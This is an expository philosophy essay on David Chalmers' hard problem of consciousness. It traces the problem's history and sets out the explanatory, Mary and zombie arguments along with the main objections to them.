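# Chalmers' hard problem of consciousness and why experiments cannot settle it

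## What the hard problem asks

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why and how physical processes, such as those in a human brain, give rise to experience. The philosopher David Chalmers used the name in a conference talk in 1994. His paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) contrasts the hard problem with "easy" problems about how the brain performs its tasks, such as telling stimuli apart or producing a spoken report. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued over the contrast ever since. Some think it marks a limit of ordinary scientific explanation, while others think it rests on a confusion and that no hard problem exists.

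Suppose a woman looks at a ripe apple and sees red. Mostly long-wavelength light reaches her retina, where three kinds of cone cell respond to it to different degrees. Later stages of the visual system compare these responses and so distinguish the light from what a cucumber would reflect. Her brain sorts the surface into a colour category, connects it with her memories of other fruit, and passes the result to the systems that control her hand and speech, so that she picks up the apple or says "red". Neuroscientists know many but not all of these steps. If they knew every one, their account would explain how she detects the light, how she classifies it, why she uses the word she does, and even how she comes to judge that she is looking at something red.

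It still seems unexplained why she also experiences the vivid look of red while her brain does all this. Chalmers asked why the processing does not go on "in the dark", without any inner feel. And given that she has some experience, we can also ask why she has this one rather than the one she has when she looks at a cucumber. Neither question is about a missing step between the retina and the mouth, since we have supposed that the account already contains all of those steps.

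### The easy problems and the word "consciousness"

Chalmers listed seven phenomena whose explanation he counted among the easy problems:

- telling stimuli in the environment apart, sorting them and reacting to them;
- bringing information together within one cognitive system;
- reporting mental states;
- a system's access to its own internal states;
- focusing attention;
- controlling behaviour deliberately;
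- the difference between being awake and being asleep.

People use the word "conscious" in several senses. A driver is conscious of a cyclist if she has noticed him and can steer accordingly, an insult is conscious if the speaker meant it, and a patient regains consciousness when he wakes up.

Chalmers calls a problem "easy" when researchers know in advance what kind of answer would solve it, though he guessed that getting the details right would take "a century or two of difficult empirical work". To explain how people report their mental states, researchers have to find the mechanism that retrieves information about those states and makes it available to speech. To explain sleep and waking, they have to find the neurophysiological processes behind the behaviour in each state. Finding the mechanism would mostly complete the explanation in both cases. In his view, nobody can name a mechanism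 whose discovery would do the same for experience.

Chalmers defined experience with a phrase from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. The phrase refers to how things are for the organism, not to a comparison. Someone who asks a woman "What was it like to give birth?" is likewise asking how things were for her. There is something it is like to be a person smelling mothballs, but presumably nothing it is like to be a mothball. A mental state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. This includes sensory experiences, and Chalmers also counted pains, emotions, mental images and the stream of conscious thought. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, and they call its felt qualities, such as the redness of red, qualia.

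Chalmers complained that too many papers begin with the mystery of subjective experience and end with a theory of something else, such as the ability to report. He therefore reserved "consciousness" for experience and used "awareness" for phenomena such as that ability. Later in the same paper, he defined the contents of awareness more precisely as the information that a system has directly available for controlling its behaviour as a whole. These definitions leave open whether awareness always brings consciousness with it, though Chalmers believed that the two go together in familiar cases.

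### Functions, reduction and possibility

The items on the list are all functions. Chalmers used "function" to mean any causal role that a state or process plays in producing behaviour, whether or not anything designed it for that role. In this sense, adrenalin has the function of making a nervous speaker's hands tremble, even though the trembling serves no purpose. He thought experience might also turn out to play an important role in cognition, but that explaining that role would not by itself explain the experience.

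A reductive explanation shows how a phenomenon follows entirely from simpler processes. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, uses digestion as an example. Once physiologists have described how muscles, acids and enzymes break food down and how the gut absorbs it, there is nothing more about digestion to explain. The simpler processes may differ between animals. A spider liquefies its prey before swallowing it, and a cow ferments grass in its rumen, but each process explains that animal's digestion.

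Physicalism, which Chalmers usually calls materialism, is the claim that the physical facts fix all the facts, whether or not anyone can explain how. For example, the mass, position and velocity of every molecule in a gas fix the gas's temperature. Physicalists think the same is true of everything else, including the taste of coffee.

A claim is a priori if reasoning can establish it without evidence from observation. For example, it is a priori that whatever stores hereditary traits and passes them on is a gene, because that is roughly what the word means. Biologists needed experiments to discover that DNA does this. But a person who knew all the facts about DNA and understood the word "gene" could work out the facts about genes by reasoning alone. Much of the dispute over the hard problem concerns whether a person who knew all the physical facts could work out the facts about experience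 in the same way.

The debate over the hard problem also involves two kinds of possibility. Something is naturally possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, and metaphysically possible if the world could have been that way, even under other laws. A stone that flies upwards when released, with nothing else acting on it, is naturally impossible, but a world in which gravity repels seems metaphysically possible. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that if heat is the motion of molecules, then no possible world has heat without that motion, whatever its laws, even though it took evidence to find this out. So reasoning alone does not always reveal that something is metaphysically impossible. Physicalists use this point to answer Chalmers's best-known argument, which starts from zombies, beings physically identical to conscious people but without experience.

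Tom Clark, who wrote one of the 26 commentaries on the 1995 paper, objected that saying experience "arises from" physical processes assumes from the start that the two are distinct. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replied that he could do without the phrase. One can instead ask why certain physical systems are conscious, and even someone who believes that experience is a brain process can ask this. This defence seems right, because the question doesn't require physicalism to be false. It requires only that the concept of performing a function differ from the concept of having an experience, which Clark granted. Whether the two concepts refer to different things is a matter for later argument.

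### The problem before 1995

In 1714, Leibniz described something close to the hard problem in section 17 of his *Monadology*. He asks the reader to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts that push one another and nothing that explains a perception. Chalmers counts the mill among the forerunners of his own arguments, though it resembles them only loosely. Leibniz used "perception" for any state in which a simple thing represents many things at once, and he distinguished it from consciousness because he held that we have perceptions we are unaware of. He also concluded that only substances without parts can perceive, which few people now believe. Scholars disagree about how the argument works. Duncan's *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* mentions one reading that bases it on inexplicability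 and another that bases it on the unity of the subject.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad came much nearer in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925). He was asking whether the behaviour of chemical compounds follows from the behaviour of their atoms, and to set practical obstacles aside he imagined a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited powers of calculation who can perceive atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry does reduce to the mechanics of particles, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia, what structure the gas has, and that it dissolves readily in water. He could also predict the changes it causes in the lining of a human nose and in the olfactory nerves, but not that those changes would come with a smell at all, let alone the particular smell of ammonia, unless someone had told him or he had smelled it himself.

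The example is forceful because Broad concedes everything else to his opponent. He left it undecided whether chemistry was reducible, and physicists have since explained chemical bonding without adding special laws for compounds, but that question never included the smell. He concluded that laws must connect microscopic structure with smells and colours, and that people have to learn these laws from observation because they cannot derive them from the laws of particles. As Chalmers points out, Broad did not consider that the world might be entirely physical even if some facts about it cannot be deduced from physical facts.

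Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" supplied the phrase that Chalmers later used and the example of the bat, whose sonar we can study in full without learning how the world seems to it. The American philosopher Joseph Levine named the missing step the explanatory gap. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), he compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that philosophers used as a stand-in for whatever pain turns out to be in the body. He argued that the first statement leaves out nothing crucial, because people knew heat by what it does, such as making the mercury rise in a thermometer, and moving molecules explain how it does these things. The second statement also explains a good deal, including how a puncture in the skin leads a person to pull away, but it does not explain why pain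 feels the way it does.

Levine made the same point using the colours of apples and cucumbers. He argued that a complete physical account of seeing red does not explain why ripe apples look as they do, because it seems just as easy to imagine the physical account of seeing green going with that look. He considered the objection that physics also contains brute facts, such as the value of the gravitational constant, which we accept without explanation, so the link between brain and feeling may not need one either. He replied that consciousness occurs only in highly organised physical systems, and that a brute fact at that level would be odd. The weak point of his case is that, as he admitted, he had no theory of when a demand for explanation is legitimate. Accordingly, he drew a more modest conclusion than Kripke, who had argued that pain cannot be the firing of C-fibres. Levine held that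 the gap is a problem for physicalism but does not show it to be false.

The ideas were therefore in circulation when Chalmers spoke in Tucson, Arizona, in April 1994. About 300 people attended the conference, according to Steve Potter, whose report *Toward a Scientific Basis for Consciousness* (1994) appeared on a mailing list the week after. He found the mood unusually enthusiastic and attributed it to the subject, which scientists had treated as taboo for most of the century. The science journalist John Horgan, in *Flashback* (2016), recalls that Chalmers rejected the neural theories of two other speakers, Christof Koch and Walter Freeman. Chalmers said such theories can connect brain processes with functions such as attention and memory, but cannot explain why experience accompanies those functions. People crowded round him afterwards. Koch was less impressed by the solution Chalmers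 went on to offer, in which information has an experiential side as well as a physical one. He asked why Chalmers did not just say that the Holy Ghost comes down on a brain and makes it conscious. Koch was closer to Chalmers on the question itself, and conceded in his own talk that a neural explanation might not solve the mind-body problem to everyone's satisfaction.

In an interview with Horgan, *How Dave Chalmers Invented the “Hard Problem”* (2015), Chalmers said that in the early 1990s he began to separate consciousness from "the straightforward stuff", such as perception and self-monitoring, and at some point found it useful to call the first hard and the second easy. He had not expected the label to catch on as it did. In 1997 he wrote that everyone had known about the problem all along, and that his paper offered "a catchy name, a minor reformulation of philosophically familiar points"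 and his own approach to them. This is fair to his predecessors but perhaps undersells the reformulation. Separating the two kinds of problem gives neuroscientists a test that Broad and Levine had not given them: they can take any theory of consciousness, identify which function it explains, and check whether it also addresses experience.

### Common misreadings

The hard problem is to explain why and how processes in the brain give rise to experience. Many people confuse it with the search for the place or process that produces experience. Francis Crick and Koch had proposed such a process in 1990, in which neurons in the cortex fire in rhythm, at between 35 and 75 cycles per second, and may thereby bind together the colour and shape of a single object. If experiments confirmed their proposal, scientists would know which process goes with experience, but not why that process, or binding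 of any kind, should feel like anything. Chalmers called the search a reasonable strategy that can shed indirect light on the problem, but an incomplete one, because a theory also has to explain the why and the how. Koch had said something similar before the Tucson meeting, in a 1992 magazine interview that Chalmers quotes. He proposed to forget about subjective feelings for the moment, since they might have no scientific solution, and to study visual awareness, by which he meant such things as a person's ability to say that there is a cup on the table and to pick it up.

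An easy problem could take longer to solve than the hard one, because a problem counts as easy when researchers know what kind of finding would explain the phenomenon. In her commentary on Chalmers' 1995 paper, the philosopher Patricia Churchland came close to the mistake of ranking the hard problem as the most difficult of the easy ones. She observed that the so-called easy problems are full of things nobody understands, and asked what systematic difference separates them from the hard one. Chalmers agreed about the ignorance and replied with one of her own examples, the brain's use of several senses at once to guide movement. Scientists know little about the mechanism, but they know that they will have explained the phenomenon once they find out how information from different sensory areas comes together and controls action.

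Churchland had classed attention, learning and short-term memory as easy problems and consciousness as the hard one, but Chalmers finds both kinds of problem within each topic. Attention selects some stimuli for further processing, which is a function and so an easy problem, but there is also something it is like to attend to a voice in a noisy room, and explaining that belongs to the hard problem. Whether the two really differ in kind is the main point in dispute, and Churchland's fellow commentator Daniel Dennett denies outright that they do. He holds that once we explain the functions there is nothing else to explain, so he does not count the hard problem as the most difficult of the easy ones.

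Chalmers never called the problem insoluble. He ended his 1995 paper by saying that there is no reason to believe it will stay unsolved forever. The philosopher Colin McGinn had argued that the human mind is not equipped to solve it, and Chalmers called such pessimism premature. He did rule out a reductive solution. In the second half of the paper he sketched a different kind, which treats experience as a basic feature of the world, as physicists treat mass and charge, and looks for the laws that connect it with physical processes. Two decades later he told Horgan that he thought there was a solution, though he sometimes wavered, and that he would be happy to see some serious mathematical candidates within 50 or 100 years. But he had conceded in 1995 that any theory of experience will keep an element of speculation that other scientific theories do not have, because no experiment whose result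 several observers can check will test it conclusively.

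## Why Chalmers says that explaining functions leaves experience unexplained

Chalmers rules out a reductive explanation of experience because of what he thinks physical accounts can explain. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* he sets out his reasoning in three lines and calls it the explanatory argument:

1. A physical account explains at most structure and function.
2. An explanation of structure and function is not enough to explain experience.
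3. Therefore, no physical account explains experience.

"Structure" means the arrangement of things in space and time, and "function" again means a causal role in producing behaviour. Describing where a thermostat's parts sit gives its structure, and describing how a warm room makes it switch off the boiler gives its function.

The conclusion is only about explanation. Showing that physicalism is false requires a further premise, that whatever no physical account can explain is not physical. Levine, for example, accepted the explanatory gap but did not think it refuted physicalism.

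### Genes and experience

Chalmers' 1995 paper supports the second line with a test. Suppose a biologist explains how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, and a student objects that she hasn't explained how it is a gene. The student has misunderstood the word "gene", because being a gene roughly means doing that job. Chalmers thinks the same of anyone who accepts an explanation of how people report their mental states but says that reportability is still unexplained.

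Now suppose the student tells a neuroscientist that she has explained how the brain distinguishes, combines and reports information, but not how anyone experiences it. He may be wrong, but he has not misunderstood the word "experience". The neuroscientist cannot dismiss his further question by pointing to what the word means.

Someone can say that a question is still unanswered without making a conceptual mistake, and yet be wrong. A person who understands both names but doesn't know that they belong to the same man could say, "You told me where Mark Twain was born, but not where Samuel Clemens was born", although she already has her answer. Chalmers discussed these two names in 1997 and replied that someone who knew all the physical facts, and understood the names, could work out that they belong to one man. For his argument to work, the question about experience must also stay open however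 much we learn about functions.

Chalmers allows that research on functions might lead someone to the insight that explains experience, but he regards that as a possible bonus. We cannot say in advance that explaining any particular function will explain experience.

### Two theories and where the question returns

Chalmers applied the argument to two theories of the time. One was Crick and Koch's account of binding, in which the neurons that represent an apple's red color and those that represent its round shape fire at the same frequency and in step. This firing may also activate working memory. Chalmers argues that if all this is correct, the theory explains how the brain combines information about the apple and keeps it for later use, but the question about experience remains. He adds that if we already knew why combining and storing information felt like anything, the synchronized firing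 would be a mere detail. He also doubts that binding is special to consciousness, since the brain may bind information that never becomes conscious.

The psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed that the mind contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously. When one has information the others need, it sends it to a "global workspace", which works like a blackboard that every processor can read. This could explain why a driver who notices a cyclist can steer round him, mention him to a passenger and remember him later. Suppose the driver experiences exactly what is in the workspace. On this theory, she experiences the cyclist because the information is available throughout her mind, but Chalmers asks why this availability should give rise to experience.

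Both ideas have lasted. Van Gulick, in *Understanding Consciousness*, describes synchronised firing as a hypothesis about binding that researchers still debate, and credits Stanislas Dehaene's group in Paris with much of the later development of the workspace theory. Their success does not count against Chalmers, because he had granted both theories for the sake of argument. But two examples cannot show that every theory will face the same question. Chalmers thought almost all recent work would, and noted that the theorist Ray Jackendoff had himself said it remained mysterious how computations "project" into experience.

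Chalmers sorted the work of the period into five strategies and wished that researchers would say which one they were following:

- **Explain something else.** The researcher studies report or the self-concept and leaves experience for later, or outside science altogether.
- **Deny the phenomenon.** The researcher holds that once we have explained functions such as access and report, there is no experience left over to explain.
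- **Claim to explain experience in full.** The researcher describes some information processing, and then experience enters the story without any account of how it got there.
- **Explain the structure of experience.** The way the visual system tells colours apart may explain why orange looks more like red than like blue, but not why colours look like anything.
- **Find the substrate.** The researcher looks for the brain processes that go with experience, as Crick and Koch did.

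Chalmers did not object to people explaining something other than experience, as long as readers do not mistake the result for a theory of experience. Work on the structure of experience has the same limit as the search for its substrate, because it assumes that experience exists and then describes its pattern.

### Adding a new ingredient

Some theorists agree that the usual methods fall short and look for something to add. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematical insight depends on brain processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Others have suggested chaotic dynamics or future discoveries in neurophysiology. Chalmers replies that none of these additions would explain experience. If Penrose is right, we learn how mathematicians recognise that a theorem is true, but that is a function, and we can still ask why a non-algorithmic process should give rise to experience. Chaos theory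 might explain how brain activity changes from moment to moment, but that would explain only the brain's dynamics. Chalmers also doubts that neurophysiologists will find "a phenomenal glow" inside a neuron.

Quantum mechanics was perhaps the most popular candidate. Chalmers suspected that people liked it because consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, so one might explain the other. Quantum effects could in principle help explain how the brain makes random choices or integrates information. On some interpretations of the theory, a particle has a definite position only when a conscious observer measures it. But a physicist who explains measurement this way has assumed that consciousness exists without explaining it.

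Chalmers challenges anyone who proposes an extra ingredient to say why it should account for experience. His own proposal, which makes experience a basic feature of the world, does not fully meet the challenge either. He admits that in a sense it does not explain why experience exists at all, but replies that physics likewise does not explain why matter exists.

### Mary in the black-and-white room

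The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published a different argument for the gap in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, but she knows every physical fact about colour vision and reasons perfectly. When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that, since she already knew all the physical facts, there must be facts that are not physical.

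Mary resembles Broad's archangel, who could not predict the smell of ammonia. Her case also supports the explanatory argument, but it concerns what a person could know, whereas the sentence about genes concerns what a word means. According to Chalmers, Mary could work out the facts about genes without leaving her room. Chalmers also mentions a real scientist in a similar position, the Norwegian biologist Knut Nordby, who had no cones in his retinas and studied the physiology of colour vision. Nordby did not know all the physical facts, so his case illustrates the argument without testing it.

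Patricia Churchland (1996) objects to this argument in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, where she discusses a Mary who lacks the cones for green. To experience green, Mary needs certain patterns of activity in her visual cortex, and reading about those patterns will not produce them. So we should expect her not to experience green, whether or not science can explain the experience. This explains why Mary does not see green, but Jackson claimed that she cannot work out what seeing green is like. She can work out how measles spreads and why it causes a rash without catching it, and only learning how it feels seems to require having it. Still, Churchland's objection weakens the final step of the argument, which concludes that experience is not physical. If experiences are brain states, someone who has never been in one may well lack a way of thinking about it, and her ignorance is then little evidence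 that it is not physical.

Other physicalists say that Mary gains an ability, such as the ability to imagine red, or that she learns an old fact in a new way. Jackson later became a physicalist and gave up his conclusion. People who accept either reply can still agree that Mary lacks something in her room that she would not lack if she were studying genes instead of color vision.

### Could future science close the gap?

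Some physicalists accept that there is a deep gap today but believe it can be closed in principle. Chalmers calls this view type C. On this view, he says, the facts about experience follow from the physical facts as a difficult theorem follows from axioms, through reasoning currently beyond us. He finds the view attractive at first sight because it takes the problem seriously without adding anything to physics.

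Churchland argues that nobody can say what neuroscience will leave unexplained, because neuroscientists lack basic ideas as well as details. For example, people can produce a recognisable signature with either hand, a foot, or a pen held in the mouth, but when she wrote, nobody knew how the brain represents a signature to make this possible. She accuses her opponents of arguing from ignorance when they conclude that consciousness must be special because we do not understand it. When someone says that he cannot imagine how neurons could produce experience, she replies that this is a fact about him. He cannot really imagine how neurons guide movement either, unless thinking "the interneurons do it" counts, and he could think the same about consciousness.

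She adds examples of scientists who misjudged which problems were hard. Astronomers expected more data to clear up a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but it took Einstein's general relativity to explain it. Finding out what stars are made of looked hopeless, because nobody could fetch a sample, until scientists identified the elements in stars by analyzing the spectrum of their light. Before 1953, many biologists thought they would have to understand how proteins fold before they could understand heredity. The structure of DNA gave them the basic answer about heredity first, and protein folding was still unsolved when she wrote.

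Chalmers answers that his argument does not rest on ignorance. He claims that the hard problem is not about how the brain performs functions, and that no discovery about the brain will change this. This seems a good answer to the charge and to the historical examples. Astronomers misjudged how difficult the problem of Mercury was, but they still knew that a solution had to predict the planet's path. Churchland's request for evidence is harder to meet. Nobody has seen a brain whose functions are all explained, so Chalmers must rely on his grasp of the concept of experience, and scientists sometimes revise their concepts.

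Nagel's version of the view depends on such a revision. In 1974 he suggested that we may be in the same position with the claim that experience is physical as a philosopher before Socrates would have been with the claim that matter is energy. Such a philosopher could have been told that the claim was true but would have lacked the concepts to understand how it could be. Nagel thought a conceptual revolution might supply the concepts we lack. Chalmers remarks that anyone who relies on a future revolution has conceded that the problem is very hard, but Nagel can accept this without weakening his view.

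Van Gulick questions the assumption that progress on the easy problems will contribute little to the hard one. He suggests that detailed models of what consciousness does may give us the insight we need. He points out that there can be no pain without someone who feels it, so he thinks we should find out whether experience can arise from parts that have none by asking how a subject could be built from such parts. This makes the problem more tractable only if an account of the subject does not also leave out experience.

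### A solution that humans cannot reach

McGinn (1989) argues in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* that some natural property of the brain explains why it gives rise to experience, but that human beings cannot form the concept of that property. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts can reach it. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot think about electrons, but there is nothing supernatural about electrons. He is sure that the brain property exists because he thinks the link between brain and experience would otherwise be a miracle or a brute fact.

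McGinn considers two ways we might discover how consciousness depends on the brain. The first is introspection, which acquaints us with our experiences but does not reveal this dependence. It also gives us concepts only of our own kinds of experience. A general theory would have to make a bat's experience intelligible to us, and McGinn thinks this is impossible for creatures without sonar. The second is to study the brain through our senses, which present things in space. He invites readers to try to think of anything they could see in a brain that would explain how experience depends on it.

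McGinn doubts that we can infer the property that explains experience, even though scientists often infer things they cannot see. He suggests that we formed the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of the objects around us. More generally, he argues, we infer only what we need to explain our data. Observations of the brain do not include experience, so we can explain them all without that property. He thinks greater intelligence alone would not overcome this obstacle. He allows that a mind might find the problem easy if it could think about brains and experiences as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection.

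Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn offers an intuition rather than an argument, and that it rests on a naive empiricism. McGinn does give reasons, but the second objection identifies a weakness in them, since physicists describe quantum states with mathematics that resembles nothing they have seen. McGinn also examines introspection and brain research separately. His argument does not rule out that a neuroscientist could compare her own experiences with recordings of her brain and find a property that explains why they match.

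### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers has a general reply to everyone who expects the gap to close, and it does not depend on the state of neuroscience. It has three steps:

1. Physics describes the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. Any truth that follows from such a description is itself about structure or dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure or dynamics.

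If all three are correct, nobody can deduce the facts about experience from physics. "Structure" now includes mathematical structure as well as arrangement in space. For example, physicists characterise electric charge as a quantity that can take certain values and affects how particles move. "Dynamics" is how such states change over time.

Chalmers expects even a finished physics to describe only structure and dynamics. He argues that relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new dynamics but nothing else, and that physicists propose a new property only when they need it to explain such things as the motion of bodies. He takes one exception seriously. Physics describes what charge does, but perhaps not what charge is in itself, and if its hidden nature counts as physical, then a complete physics would go beyond structure and dynamics. In *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness*,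 Brown presents the reply as a dilemma. Brown says future science will either find more structure and function, which would still leave experience unexplained, or go beyond them, which looks like admitting "dualism of some sort". But going beyond them need not mean dualism, because someone can think that experience belongs to the hidden nature of matter without believing in two kinds of thing.

The second step fits the familiar successes of science. One can in principle deduce a hurricane from facts about molecules of air and water, and though the result may be surprising, it is still an arrangement of matter in motion. Some physicalists argue that physical facts explain how a brain represents a ripe apple, and that representing it in the right way is experiencing it. Chalmers answers that "represent" has two meanings. If it means responding suitably to the apple, a physical account can explain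 it, but the question about experience remains. If it means having an experience as of an apple, it already includes the experience we wanted to explain. Van Gulick's term "subject" is arguably ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean a system that keeps track of its own states or someone to whom things appear.

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, disputes the contrast between experience and the rest of science. He argues that there is a gap even between a water molecule and the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that make it up, since the molecule is a whole and the atoms are its parts. If he is right, even chemistry needs a linking principle, so needing one does not make experience special. But the principle that atoms can compose a molecule applies to wholes of every kind, and Mary could not learn from it what red looks like. So the objection weakens the claim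 that explanations elsewhere in science have no gaps more than it weakens the claim that experience is hard to explain.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Experience does have a structure. Orange, for example, lies between red and yellow. A person blind from birth could learn how all the colours resemble one another and still not know how any of them looks. Chalmers concludes that there is more to the experience than its structure. His opponents can reply that this shows only what it is like to learn a structure from a description, which is close to Churchland's reply about Mary.

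Anyone who thinks, as Dennett does, that explaining the functions explains everything must reject Chalmers' claim that truths about experience go beyond structure and dynamics. Van Gulick must reject it too if his functional models are to yield experience, unless he can show how to deduce truths that go beyond structure and dynamics from truths about structure and dynamics alone. McGinn can accept all three steps of Chalmers' argument for any physics that humans could produce, but he must hold that a complete account of nature contains more than structure and dynamics. Nagel can say the same, or he can accept every step and deny that experience must be deducible from physics to be physical.

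Churchland's position is the hardest to classify. In 1997 Chalmers took her, with some hesitation, to believe that only functions need explaining. She may instead reject the sharp distinction between what follows from a concept and what we discover by observation. Without that distinction, no one can settle in advance what neuroscience will leave unexplained. Churchland recalls that William Harvey made progress on the heart when he stopped asking where it concocts animal spirits and asked how much blood it pumps in an hour. Chalmers grants that our concept of experience could be confused and that better reasoning might one day dissolve the problem, but he wants to see the argument that would do it. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts that the gap will close, but Churchland predicts only that we will not know whether it will until we have done much more neuroscience.

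## The zombie thought experiment and the argument built on it

Someone can accept that no physical account explains experience and still believe that experience is physical. Levine and Nagel left that option open. Chalmers wants to rule it out, and his best-known argument against it is about whether the world could have been physically just as it is without anyone having experiences, rather than about what scientists can explain.

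### What a zombie is

A zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious being but without experience. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) describes his own zombie twin. Chalmers is looking out of a window at some trees while he eats a chocolate bar, and he has a dull ache in his right shoulder. The twin has the same brain state and the same surroundings. He can tell the trees from the sky, turn his attention to the chocolate and complain about his shoulder. But he does not experience the green of the trees, the taste of the chocolate or the ache, and there is nothing it is like to be him.

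Unlike philosophers' zombies, film zombies have trouble controlling their behaviour and seem to know little about their own states of mind. They may also have experiences since, as the philosopher Ned Block pointed out, they presumably taste something when they eat their victims.

The definition of a zombie requires a physical duplicate because many physicalists accept that a robot could behave like a person, or even process information as a person does, and feel nothing. They can say that the robot lacks experience because it is made of the wrong materials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, a zombie threatens physicalism only if it has every physical property that physicalists think we have, and its movements have physical explanations, as ours do.

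Chalmers also describes beings that differ less from us than zombies do. A partial zombie lacks some of the experiences of its conscious double. It might see colours as we do but feel no pain, although it winces and cries out when someone sticks a pin in it. An invert has different experiences from its double. It might experience blue where you experience red, but it learned the word "red" by looking at apples and fire engines, as you did, so it calls them red too. Chalmers also describes a zombie world, a universe physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experience.

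The possibility of even a tiny difference in experience between physical duplicates would refute physicalism. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers imagines a physical double who, for one moment, experiences a slightly different shade at one point in the background of her visual field. If she is possible, the physical facts do not fix all the facts about experience. This example avoids some objections that apply only to complete zombies, such as the puzzle of whether a zombie is lying when it says that it is in pain.

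### Where the idea came from

Descartes came close to the idea of a zombie. He thought the behaviour of animals was purely mechanical, but that no machine could use language creatively or respond sensibly to every kind of situation. He concluded that human bodies need an immaterial mind to work properly. On his view there could be no zombies, because a body without a mind would soon behave in noticeably different ways from a normal human.

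In the nineteenth century, many scientists came to believe that every physical event, including every human movement, has a sufficient physical cause. Some, such as T. H. Huxley, concluded that experience is a by-product of the brain that affects nothing, a view known as epiphenomenalism. The British philosopher G. F. Stout attacked this view in 1931 by describing what philosophers now call a zombie world. He argued that if experience does nothing, it should be credible that human bodies would have gone on building bridges, speaking in Parliament and "arguing about materialism" even if nobody had ever experienced anything. He thought common sense would find this incredible.

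John Perry argued in 2001 that anyone who takes zombies seriously must think that experience has no effects, and Stout's example may suggest the same. Chalmers replies that many physicalists find zombies conceivable while holding that experience is a brain process and affects behaviour as other brain processes do. Even someone who believes, with Descartes, that an immaterial mind moves the body can conceive of a world in which the body makes the same movements, some without a cause.

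In 1970 the philosopher Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" whose brain states match ours in all their physical and chemical properties, but who feels no pain and sees no colours. Campbell offered him as a counterexample to the theory that mental states are brain states. Robert Kirk published two papers on such beings in 1974 and, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Zombies and Consciousness*, was the first to call them zombies. Kirk later recalled that in his excitement he had thought the idea was enough to demolish the theories of the leading materialists. He now argues that zombies are not even conceivable, and he writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that his 1974 arguments "fall well short of their target".

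In lectures published in 1972, Kripke gave a similar argument and an image that nearly everyone in the debate now uses. In the image, God has created every particle in the universe and settled how each one moves. The question is whether he must do anything more to make people conscious, and a physicalist has to say no.

### Why it does not matter that there are no zombies

Chalmers' argument needs only the claim that zombies could have existed under other laws of nature. He does not believe that they exist, and he thinks they are probably not even possible under the actual laws, so that an atom-by-atom copy of him would be conscious.

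A physicalist cannot answer the argument by saying that the laws of nature rule zombies out. Chalmers agrees that they do, because he thinks our world has basic laws linking brains with experiences, in addition to the laws of physics. He and the physicalist disagree about whether the particles would guarantee experience without these further laws.

### The argument, premise by premise

Let P be the complete physical truth about the world, which covers every fundamental particle and field. Let Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. "P and not Q" then describes a zombie world. Chalmers argues as follows:

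1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

Zombies are conceivable if reasoning alone cannot rule them out. This is a fact about our concepts, not about what the world contains, so Chalmers needs a premise connecting conceivability to possibility. Most of the dispute is about that premise. He also needs a premise connecting the possibility of zombies to physicalism, because physicalism is a claim about our world and the zombies are in a different possible world.

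Kripke's image shows how a merely possible world can matter to ours. Once God has placed the molecules in a glass of water and settled how they move, he need do nothing more to make the water liquid. A duplicate with the same molecules moving in the same way, but without liquid, makes no sense. If zombies are possible, however, God could have stopped after the physics and left everyone without experience, so the experience we have is something beyond the physics.

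P covers the whole universe because a person's experience might depend partly on her surroundings. *Chalmers' Zombie Argument* (Kind, 2011) gives one version of the argument for a single zombie and another for a zombie world. Someone who thinks surroundings matter could dismiss a single zombie whose surroundings differ from those of its conscious double, but not a zombie world, where everything physical is the same as in ours.

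Physicalists can allow that some possible world has all our physics and a ghost as well, since they claim only that our world has no ghosts. Some philosophers have used this to argue that physicalism is compatible with the possibility of zombies. They imagine a world physically like ours in which something non-physical stops brains from producing experience. Chalmers can exclude such worlds by adding "and that is all" to P, so that the argument concerns only worlds that contain what the physical facts require and nothing more.

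The argument also assumes that Q is true. If nobody had ever been conscious, a zombie world would be our own world and would not threaten physicalism.

Descartes argued that his mind and body could not be the same thing because he could imagine his mind existing without his body. Most philosophers reject this argument, because a person can also imagine that the morning star is not the evening star, although both are Venus. Chalmers says that his own argument is different because it concerns whether all the physical facts together leave the facts about experience open, not whether two things are identical. This is a real difference, but he still has to infer what is possible from what we can conceive, and cases like Venus are the standard reason for doubting that anyone can.

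### Why Chalmers finds zombies conceivable

Chalmers admits that it is hard to prove that something is conceivable. He compares zombies with a unicycle a mile high. Nobody has built one, but the description makes sense, and anyone who says it contains a contradiction should be able to say roughly where. He thinks the same is true of zombies. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because everyone agrees about what a unicycle is, whereas philosophers disagree about what "conscious" means. Those who think it means performing certain functions deny that zombies are conceivable.

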